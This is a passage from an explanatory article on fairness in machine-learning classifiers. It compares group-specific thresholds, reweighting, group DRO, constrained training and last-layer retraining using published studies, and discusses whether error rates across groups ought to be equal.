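| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all people who qualify | 69.8% |

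Under the first two rules, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than non-defaulters in other groups. Equal opportunity removed this gap but reduced profit by about 7%. Equalized odds reduced profit by almost 20%, because the score predicted default better for white people than for minorities. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that better accuracy to turn away more white defaulters, while equalized odds makes the lender judge every group as poorly as the one whose defaults are hardest to predict. Equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so non-defaulters of every race found it slightly harder to qualify.

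The order of the percentages matters more than their exact values, because the lender is imaginary and default on any account is much more common than default on one new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account because it shows the difference between the two fairness rules more clearly.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that these rules rightly make the lender bear the cost of poor prediction. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn which members of a small group are good borrowers, and those borrowers may be refused loans as a result. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost and can reduce it by predicting better. They therefore recommend investing in better inputs and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer an option.

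### Why simple thresholds are hard to beat

In theory, changing thresholds after training may lose little compared with building fairness into the model. Hardt and colleagues proved that the best classifier with equalized odds can be derived from the best possible score and people's group membership. If a model's score is only close to the best possible one, the classifier derived from it is also close to the best. For example, suppose that at every threshold, the model's FPR and true-positive rate in each group are within one percentage point of those of the best possible score. If the worst error has a loss of 1, the derived classifier's average loss is at most 0.028 higher than that of the best classifier with equalized odds.

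Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, searched all possible decision rules, including those a model learns in training, for ones that no other rule could beat on both performance and fairness. For fairness measures based on a single rate, such as the FNR, every such rule sets a separate threshold for each group on people's true probability of being positive. In one of their examples, a training method that was not given group membership still produced different thresholds for different groups.

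Wilms and Heitz found that, for some other fairness measures, the mathematically optimal rule can select the people in one group who are least likely to be positive. This can happen, for example, when fairness means that decisions benefit both groups equally. Such a rule can seem unfair to people within that group because it passes over the most qualified.

### A comparison of 11,000 models

The method of Hardt and colleagues prompted hundreds of papers that claimed to improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested such claims by training 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from a US census survey and covered income, employment, commuting, health insurance and changes of address. The sixth covered medical spending. They combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods that change the training data or the training itself,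 and also trained each kind of model without any fairness method. They tried 50 settings for each combination.

Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in earlier comparisons of threshold adjustment with other methods. Threshold adjustment usually had to equalize error rates exactly, while the other methods could leave a small gap and so stay more accurate. The methods also started from different models, so a new method could look fairer or more accurate just because its underlying scores were better.

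Cruz and Hardt removed the first flaw by adjusting thresholds to leave a gap of any chosen size. To address the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which undoes a model's fairness adjustment by keeping its scores but giving each group the threshold that makes the model most accurate.

Suppose a fairness-trained model has an accuracy of 80% and an error-rate gap of 5 points, while an ordinary model has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 20 points. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the first model's accuracy only to 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points should give an accuracy of at least 80%.

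On each dataset, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness, and adjusted its thresholds for each group. At every size of error-rate gap, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as every other model, within the margin of error. Before this adjustment, the most accurate model on the income task had error rates that differed by up to 38 percentage points among four racial groups, and by up to 16 when the comparison included only Black and white people.

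On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model was trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the method helped in these cases by producing more accurate scores. Some fairness methods take about ten times as much computing time as ordinary training, which may partly explain the higher accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt also illustrate why tolerating a small gap can be sensible. In one example, exact equality required random decisions, but allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need for randomness and let each group stay closer to its own best threshold.

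All six datasets were tables of facts about people, such as age and education. Standard models probably come close to the best possible score on such data, which is when theory favours thresholds. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they note that thresholds can be far from optimal in some artificial cases.

Some evidence comes from language models. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o for the probability of each answer and of each demographic group, then trained a small, separate classifier to make fair decisions from these probabilities. This worked well on two text datasets and three tabular ones, especially with little training data. But they used several fairness methods to train the classifier, so the result supports correcting a finished model more than it supports separate thresholds in particular.

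Two newer studies also suggest that complexity adds little. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used artificial records designed to protect privacy, and found post-processing more effective and reliable than changing the training data or the training method, although some versions worked better than others. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined fairness training with post-processing on two tabular datasets. The combination usually performed better than one of the two methods alone but worse than the other.

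### Why accuracy still matters

A more accurate score lets a developer choose from better combinations of error rates, and the threshold set for each group determines which combination that group gets.

But it matters whose predictions improve. Suppose the developers of the 90% test can afford the better measurement, with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, for only one group. Without a fairness constraint, overall accuracy rises to 94.5% whichever group they choose. With equalized odds, it is 84% if they improve the test for A and 90% if they improve it for B. Equalized odds limits every group to error rates that all groups can reach, so better predictions for A are mostly wasted until predictions for B improve too.

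### Four public programs with limited places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested threshold adjustment on four programs that can help only a fixed number of people or inspect a fixed number of buildings. The researchers had worked with governments on three of them. The fourth was hypothetical, based on public data from a website where US teachers raise money for their classrooms.

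| Program | What the model predicts | Base rate | Places | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Kansas | A jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections in San Jose | A safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for students in El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to grade |
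| Help with classroom fundraising | Missing the funding goal | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

A program ranks people or buildings by risk and selects from the top until its places are filled. The models found two to four times as many positive cases as random selection would, but even the best models had large disparities between groups. In the outreach program, the true-positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others. In the student program, the disparity reached 250%.

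These are ratios of true-positive rates. Rodolfa and colleagues chose them because even an excellent model has a false-negative rate close to 100% when there are few places. For example, true-positive rates of 3% and 2% have a ratio of 1.5, but the corresponding false-negative rates, 97% and 98%, are almost equal.

To remove the disparities, the researchers divided the places between the groups so that the program would reach the same share of positive cases in each. They worked out the division on one set of cases and tested it on a later set, as a real program would have to. This greatly reduced the disparities, and it changed the share of places that went to positive cases by less than one percentage point in every program.

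The loss can be this small because each place taken from one group goes to the other. Suppose the outreach program replaces 50 people who each have a 52% risk with 50 people from another group who each have a 48% risk. On average, it then reaches only two fewer people who would have returned to jail.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the loss of accuracy stayed small. There were few places, so people just above and just below the cutoff were both quite likely to have the predicted outcome, and the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. They did not test these explanations directly. When they varied the number of places in the outreach program, the loss stayed negligible, but they expect it to grow in programs that reach much further down the ranking.

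The same team tested other fairness methods on the four programs in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021). Removing group membership from the data, resampling the training cases and adding a fairness requirement to training gave inconsistent results, while separate thresholds consistently removed the disparities. In *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021), Ghani says developers have to design for fairness deliberately because "off-the-shelf systems won't work".

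### Why equalizing odds cost more on COMPAS data

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) reports larger losses of accuracy from equalizing odds on three standard datasets. The table shows its results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The gap is the average of the between-group differences in the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Gap |
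|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 66.2% → 62.4% | 15.0 → 0.4 points |
| Adult income, by sex | 86.9% → 84.4% | 7.3 → 0.2 |
| German credit, by age | 74.8% → 72.9% | 5.3 → 2.2 |

Two other kinds of model also fell to about 62% accuracy on the COMPAS data. About 45% of the defendants in ProPublica's data had a new arrest, so a classifier that flagged nobody would be right about 55% of the time. The four-point loss from equalizing the odds was about a third of the models' advantage over that classifier.

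Each published gap is an average of the signed differences between groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate, so a positive difference in one could cancel out a negative difference in the other. An average near zero doesn't prove that both rates were equal across groups.

Arévalo and Oliva found a larger loss of accuracy partly because they equalized two error rates, while Rodolfa and colleagues equalized one. For the imaginary lender, equalizing a second error rate nearly tripled the loss of profit. The two studies also measured accuracy differently. Rodolfa and colleagues counted how many of a fixed number of places went to positive cases, while Arévalo and Oliva counted errors about everyone.

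The size of the original gap seems to matter too. COMPAS had the largest gaps and lost the most accuracy with all three kinds of model. The COMPAS predictions were also weak to begin with, and when a score is weak, each additional true positive comes with many false positives.

For models that use group membership as an input, Arévalo and Oliva propose an alternative that reduces accuracy less. The method scores each person twice, once as a member of each group, and averages the two scores. On the COMPAS data, it lowered accuracy by less than one point but removed only about a third of the gap. It can't correct for other inputs that differ between the groups, such as the number of previous arrests.

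Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their comparison because of serious problems with how the data were collected. The four-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how large the loss from equalizing error rates would be in a real court, though it does show that the loss is not always negligible, as it was in the four public programs.

### When adjusting thresholds makes a gap worse

Separate thresholds can also create a gap where there was almost none. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a popular threshold-adjustment tool in eight evaluations, including some in lending, health care and education. For law school data, equalizing the odds reduced one model's largest error-rate gap from 53 percentage points to less than one. For loans to farm businesses, it increased the gap between types of business from 7 points to 18 with one model,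 and from 0.5 to 5 with another.

Narla saw a similar pattern when using the tool to equalize the share of people flagged in each group. The gap shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, the tool had set its thresholds on the same data used to train the model. When it set them on new data, the gap shrank there too.

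An apparent loss of accuracy from a fairness adjustment can also come from a change in what the tool optimizes. Narla's tool gave equal weight to the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate instead of maximizing ordinary accuracy. When positives are rare, this leads to many more positive predictions. On one set of consumer loans, a model had predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers. After adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. The ratio between the poorest and richest borrowers' predicted default rates fell from 2.8 to almost exactly 1, but only because the model flagged far more people in both groups.

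## Training methods that target the worst-served group

Separate thresholds leave a model's scores unchanged. If the scores poorly distinguish people with positive outcomes from those with negative ones in one group, the developer has to change how the model learns. Several training methods do this by giving more weight to groups for which ordinary training works poorly. These methods usually require group membership only in the training data, whereas separate thresholds usually require it for every new decision.

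### Why ordinary training gives a small group little weight

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L_A(θ) and L_B(θ) for its average loss in groups A and B, and p_A and p_B for the groups' shares of the training data. Ordinary training minimises

p_A × L_A(θ) + p_B × L_B(θ)

In the hospital example, A supplies 95% of the cases and B 5%. If the losses are 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, the average loss is 0.23, and B accounts for only 0.04 of it.

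Training consists of many small steps, each of which changes the parameters to lower this average. Suppose a change would lower the loss in A by 0.01 but raise it in B by 0.1. The average would fall by 0.0045, so ordinary training would tend to make the change.

A group's share of the data may also be an accident of data collection. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers patients grouped by the medical tests they have had. Each group's share then depends on how often doctors ordered that combination of tests, not on how much an error would harm those patients.

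### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest remedy multiplies each group's loss by a fixed weight, w:

w_A × p_A × L_A(θ) + w_B × p_B × L_B(θ)

A common choice of weight is one divided by the group's share. Each case in A then gets a weight of 1.05 and each case in B a weight of 20, so the objective becomes L_A(θ) + L_B(θ). The change described above would now raise the objective by 0.09, so the training step would avoid it.

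Resampling has a similar effect. In upsampling, the program picks a group at random and then a case from that group, so it trains on cases from B as often as cases from A. In subsetting, the developer discards cases from the larger group until the sizes match. The hospital would have to discard 90,000 of its 100,000 cases.

A developer concerned about missed diagnoses has to divide people by diagnosis as well as by group, because nine in ten people in B are healthy. The weights are then 200 for sick people in B and 22 for healthy people in B. But a flexible model trained with these weights would give a score of about 0.5 to someone whose true risk is 10%. Its scores would no longer be calibrated, and part of the fall in the FNR would come from flagging more people, as if the hospital had lowered its threshold.

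### Raising the weight of the group with the highest loss

Fixed weights depend on a group's size, but a small group may be easy to predict and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, sets the weights during training instead. Its objective is to

minimise over θ the larger of L_A(θ) and L_B(θ)

With more than two groups, it minimises the highest loss among them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a practical way to do this for large networks. In simplified form, each training step has three parts:

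1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters to lower the loss under the new weights.

With equal starting weights and η = 1, the update looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| exp(loss) | 1.22 | 2.23 |
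| Weight × exp(loss) | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Weight after | 0.35 | 0.65 |

If the losses stayed the same, the next update would raise B's weight to 0.77. Once B's loss fell below A's, weight would start to move back to A. Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra calculation added less than 5% to the running time.

Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss rather than making losses equal. Group A's loss has no effect on the objective as long as it stays below group B's. If outcomes in B are inherently harder to predict, B may keep the highest loss however the groups are weighted, and the model can then get worse for A without getting better for B.

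### Putting a price on the gap

Constrained training aims at the gap directly. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and minimises the average loss subject to the condition that the groups' FNRs differ by no more than ε. In practice, the training program minimises

average loss + λ × (FNR gap − ε)

where λ is a price that the program adjusts as it goes. After each step, it adds η × (gap − ε) to λ, but never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose λ is 1, η is 2, the gap is 35 percentage points and the limit is 5. The price rises to 1 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.6, so the next change to the model puts more emphasis on the gap. If the gap later fell to 2 points, the price would drop slightly, to 1.54. An error rate jumps whenever a case crosses the threshold, so programs usually replace it with a smoother measure during training.

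When B has the higher FNR, this penalty gives more weight to each missed sick person in B and less to each one in A. The model can therefore meet the limit by missing more sick people in A. This may be one reason why a method that penalised differences between groups often made predictions worse for both groups in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues.

### Which causes these methods can act on

All three methods can correct a model's poor fit to a small group, provided that fitting one group better means fitting the other worse. Group DRO and reweighting can also reduce reliance on a misleading cue, but the developer has to know the cue, and the data must include cases that contradict it, such as the blond men in CelebA. Constrained training can narrow a gap that arises from unequal base rates, but it does so by moving away from the best possible score, which lowers accuracy.

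Training on equal numbers of examples from each group does not always remove the gaps between them. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) compressed large training sets into small synthetic ones. They found that gaps persisted when the groups differed in the patterns that predict the outcome, even after correcting for group size.

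None of the methods can supply missing information. Reweighting also adds no new cases, so a model may memorise the few it has from group B.

Faulty labels can make these methods harmful. In the earlier example, doctors recorded 150 sick people in B as healthy. Group DRO would count correct alarms about these people as errors. It would then give more weight to the people in B recorded as healthy, which would train the program to miss those 150.

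### The first group DRO experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO in 2019 on two image tasks and one text task, each with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" often but not always indicate a contradiction.

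At first, group DRO mostly failed because the networks were large enough to fit nearly every training case, including those in the smallest groups. When every group's training loss is close to zero, changing the weight given to each group has almost no effect. The networks still did badly on new cases from the smallest groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a network can memorise the few minority cases while still relying on the misleading cue for the other cases.

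Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues used strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form penalises large parameters, and they had to make this penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength. Another is to stop training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new cases:

| | Ordinary training, full length | Group DRO, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
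|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping alone did not improve accuracy on the worst group, and on the image tasks it made that accuracy much lower. When a network can't fit all the training data, ordinary training fits the small groups worst. Overall accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower with early-stopped group DRO than with full-length ordinary training.

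Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with reweighting by group size, after tuning both. On the image tasks, reweighting achieved most of the gain. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with reweighting and 91.4% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, reweighting reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, seemingly because it made the network fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

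### Retraining only the last layer

Another method requires less computation. The developer trains the network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on held-out cases, which the network has not yet seen. In the standard version, every group makes up an equal share of these cases. The method works if the network has already learned the relevant features, such as the shape of the bird, but its last layer relies too heavily on the background. Only the held-out cases need group labels.

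Earlier researchers had reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the held-out cases were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself helped. To find out why, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups' size, separately for the original training and for the retraining.

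Retraining the last layer on held-out cases substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when those cases were better balanced than the training data. The results were about the same as those from training the whole network on data with the same balance. Across the different balances, the correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.9 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, but it was weaker on CelebA. Last-layer retraining therefore seems to be mainly a way to rebalance the data using less compute.

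It is also more stable. When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks with upweighting or upsampling, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer could recover much of the lost accuracy. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed both the drop and the recovery.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large the weights should be when a developer retrains the last layer. They studied two classes, a common one and a rare one, but the approach also extends to groups. The usual weight for the rare class is the ratio of the two shares, r. If π is the rare class's share, and δ is the number of parameters in the last layer divided by the number of retraining cases, the weight that equalizes the error rates is

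r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, r is 4. With five retraining cases per parameter, δ is 0.2 and the formula gives a weight of 7. The usual weight would leave the rare class with a higher error rate than the common class.

The formula works only if δ, the number of last-layer parameters divided by the number of retraining cases, is less than 2π, where π is the class's share of the data. For a class with a 10% share and a last layer with 500 parameters, the developer would need more than 2,500 retraining cases. With fewer, no weight could equalize the error rates. Stromberg and colleagues derived this for bell-curve data and squared loss. On real photos, they also found that the best weight was generally larger when there were fewer cases.

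### Fairness training for tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. To make predictions for a new table, it takes some rows with known outcomes as input and needs no further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 120 tasks from US census data, covering five outcomes, eight states and three ways of grouping people (by sex, age or race).

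They also trained their own model, FairTFM, on 300,000 artificial tables. In each table, they picked a column at random to stand for group membership. FairTFM has one output that predicts the outcome and another that tries to guess the group. Training adjusts the part of the network that both outputs share so as to minimise

loss in predicting the outcome − λ × loss in guessing the group

The shared part therefore learns to leave out information about the group. Here λ is a fixed price on group information, not an adjustable price on an error-rate gap. Averaged over the 120 tasks, the results were:

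| Model | Accuracy | FNR gap | Larger of the FNR and FPR gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 9.6 points | 14.0 points |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 2.5 | 7.2 |

The ordinary foundation models TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5 were more than two points more accurate than XGBoost, but their error-rate gaps were about the same. Kenfack and colleagues nevertheless describe these two as the least fair models.

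Compared with TabPFNv2.5, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had gaps about a third smaller but was four points less accurate. Much of that drop in accuracy is probably due to FairTFM's small size. Kenfack and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the same kind of artificial data without the fairness part. On ten of the tasks, this network was about as accurate as FairTFM with λ = 0.7 but had larger gaps. At λ = 25, however, the fairness part clearly reduced accuracy.

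For comparison, Kenfack and colleagues applied constrained training to standard models, using a 2018 method by Agarwal and colleagues. When they predicted income in Alabama, constrained training gave better combinations of accuracy and error-rate gap for age groups, while FairTFM did as well or better for men and women. On 12 tasks from other sources, constrained training reduced XGBoost's AUC from 0.80 to about 0.70, while FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had an AUC of 0.80. The 2018 method produces a random mixture of several models, which ranks people less well than one model with graded scores.

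### Training without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, and many organisations do not have these labels. They can instead give more weight to cases that an ordinary model gets wrong, since many of them may come from neglected groups. Automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues examined, retrains the last layer with weights proportional to exp(−γ × the probability the model gave to the right answer). With γ = 4, a case to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one to which it gave 0.9. But cases with wrongly recorded or unpredictable outcomes also get high weights.

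In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the training cases in half by how clearly the network's internal numbers point to the right answer. The less clear half contains more of the cases that contradict a misleading cue. They train the network to do well on both halves, then retrain its last layer on cases with known groups. Average worst-group accuracy on the real-world benchmarks was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The method still needs some cases with group labels, and the figures for earlier methods came from papers that used different set-ups.

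Training with estimated groups can work nearly as well as training with the true ones. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on five tabular datasets when its method estimated the groups and 73.7% when it used the true ones. Group DRO with true groups reached 71.8%.

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, estimate people's groups from other facts about them. For the Adult income data, they used age, marital status and relationship status to estimate gender. They then removed the part of each input that the estimated group could predict, and trained a logistic regression to minimise

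prediction loss + λ × the association between the predictions and the estimated group

They compared this with an ordinary model and with a constrained model that used the true groups:

| | Accuracy, Adult | Error-rate gap, Adult | Accuracy, COMPAS | Error-rate gap, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 85.6% | 4.6 points | 68.1% | 24.2 points |
| Constrained, true groups | 84.5% | 4.0 | 67.4% | 15.4 |
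| Lin and Booth, estimated groups | 83.7% | 2.5 | 67.8% | 13.0 |

On COMPAS, the gap fell by almost half with almost no loss of accuracy. But the estimates of people's race were poor, with an AUC of 0.62. On Adult, the accuracy of Lin and Booth's model varied by about four points between random splits of the data, so it is uncertain how much accuracy is lost there.

The loss of accuracy depends on whether the best predictor of the outcome also reveals the group. In one of Lin and Booth's simulations it did, and the error rate rose from about 10% to as much as 30% as they increased λ. In another, the best predictor was unrelated to the group, and the error rate stayed between 18% and 25%.

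Lin and Booth caution that they assess fairness using estimated groups, so their figures may overstate the protection that people in the true groups get. To check this, a developer would need a test set that records people's true groups.

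## Should error rates be equal, and what does the law allow?

Developers can narrow a gap in error rates in several ways, most of which have drawbacks. Whether they should do so depends on whether the groups' error rates ought to be equal and whether the law permits the adjustment.

### The case for equal error rates

The main argument for equal error rates is that people who are alike in the respect that matters for a decision should face the same risk of error. Suppose that a risk score leads judges to detain 40% of the defendants in one group who would not reoffend, but only 14% of those in another. All these defendants have the same claim to go free, yet those in the first group are nearly three times as likely to be jailed needlessly. The argument also applies to sick patients whom a test might miss and to borrowers who would repay but might be refused a loan.

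*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) connects this view to indirect discrimination, the legal idea that a rule can discriminate by its effects even if it treats everyone the same on paper. Hardt and colleagues give a more practical argument, that requiring equal error rates makes the decision-maker bear the consequences of predicting badly.

### The objection from risk distributions

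Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue against equalizing error rates. A group's error rates depend on how risk is spread across all its members, including those far from the threshold, so error rates can differ between groups even when a court judges everyone by the same standard.

For example, suppose a court detains everyone with at least a 25% chance of committing a violent crime if released, and that it knows these chances exactly:

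| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 40% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 10% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
| Detained people who would not have offended | 300 | 120 |
| All people who would not have offended | 750 | 840 |
| FPR | 40% | 14% |
| FNR | 20% | 50% |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, but the FPR is nearly three times as high in A as in B. To raise B's FPR to A's level, the court would have to detain 240 people in B with a 10% risk while releasing everyone in A with that risk. To lower A's FPR to B's level, it would have to release about 320 people in A with a 40% risk while detaining everyone in B with that risk.

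Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same problem in the Broward County data. About 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. A threshold of 25% makes sense if society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Equal FPRs would require thresholds of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper reverses the two groups in one sentence, but its argument only works in this order.) These thresholds would harm both groups if victims mostly come from the offender's own community. White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% would go to jail unnecessarily, and black communities would suffer most of the crimes committed by released black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%.

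Worse predictions can also equalize the FPRs. Corbett-Davies and Goel replaced the scores of more and more low-risk and high-risk black defendants with the average score of those defendants. The black FPR fell to the white level only when the scores were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57. The original AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so less accurate ranking did not cause the higher black FPR. This weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument, because better data on black defendants would not necessarily have closed the gap.

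### Replies to the objection

The example assumes that the court knows everyone's true risk. If biased labels, such as arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood, inflate one group's scores, a shared threshold is stricter for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less biased.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) argues that a lender that systematically underestimates a group's creditworthiness lends it too little, so fairness rules that increase lending to the group are more likely to help it. But error rates calculated from faulty labels are also faulty, so equalizing them may correct too much or too little.

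Whether two people have "the same risk" also depends on what the decision-maker chooses to measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that looks only at applicants' zip codes and so refuses nearly all black applicants, including those whose income and credit history would show them to be good borrowers. The bank's scores can still be calibrated by group. A high FNR among black applicants would be a reason to investigate, even for someone who doesn't think error rates have to be equal.

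A single threshold is not always best, either. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, or that easier credit for one group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Either effect could justify separate thresholds, but not necessarily thresholds that equalize error rates.

When the labels are sound and the scores use all the relevant information, the objection is therefore a strong argument against moving thresholds to equalize error rates. It is a much weaker reason to ignore a gap, because checking whether those conditions hold requires investigating what caused the gap.

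### Closing a gap by serving one group worse

A developer can also close a gap by making the model worse for the better-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this "levelling down" when it does not help the other group.

Suppose the hospital in the first example can lower the FNR in B from 40% to 20% before false alarms become unacceptable. The FNR in A is 5%, so a gap of 15 points remains. The hospital can close that gap only by raising the FNR in A to 20%. It would then miss 1,425 more sick people in A and find no more in B.

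Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why fairness software tends to do this. Most definitions of fairness require the groups' rates to match but do not specify at what level, so the software picks the level that keeps accuracy highest. Changing decisions about borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have borderline cases. The software therefore flags more of them in one group and fewer in the other.

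Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, the worse-off group's results improved and the better-off group's declined. These examples do not show how much of the decline was avoidable. Developers may not notice the decline, because standard reports give only the difference between the groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in true-positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

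Mittelstadt and colleagues think leveling down is sometimes justified. When a resource is scarce, one group may have to give up an unfair advantage so that others can have a share. For example, a college that spends far more on men's sports than on women's may be unable to afford the men's level of funding for everyone. Leveling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to all couples until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly hold back a model until it works acceptably for every group. But diagnosing one patient accurately does not take accuracy away from another, so neither argument supports deliberately missing cancers.

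### A minimum standard for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum level of performance in every group instead of equal performance. If the hospital required an FNR of at most 20%, it would have to improve detection in B but would gain nothing by worsening detection in A. It could meet the standard with separate thresholds or a better model. Performance in one group could fall only if that were necessary to help another.

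Someone still has to choose the minimum. Setting it too low allows large gaps, but if it is too high, a weak model can meet it only by flagging almost everyone. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on false alarms. If no threshold meets both requirements for a group, the hospital needs a better model or better inputs.

### Which error matters in which use

A decision-maker can work out a sensible threshold from the harm that each kind of error does. If correct decisions do no harm, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

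harm of a false positive ÷ (harm of a false positive + harm of a false negative)

In cancer screening, a false positive usually leads to another scan, while a false negative can delay treatment until it is too late. If a false negative is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the hospital should flag everyone whose risk of cancer is at least 5%. The false negative rate is then the most important rate to compare between groups, although false positives still matter if the next step is an invasive biopsy.

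In a detention decision, a false positive jails someone who would not have offended. If that is as bad as failing to prevent a crime, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk of offending, and if it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. The FPR deserves far more attention here than in screening. A false positive also harms the defendant while a false negative harms a future victim, whereas in screening both errors mainly harm the patient.

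Which error rates to compare between groups can depend on how a technology is used. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of face recognition. When police use it to search a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. When the authorities use it to check that someone is complying with immigration conditions, a missed match can make that person appear to have broken them.

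### Does fairness cost accuracy?

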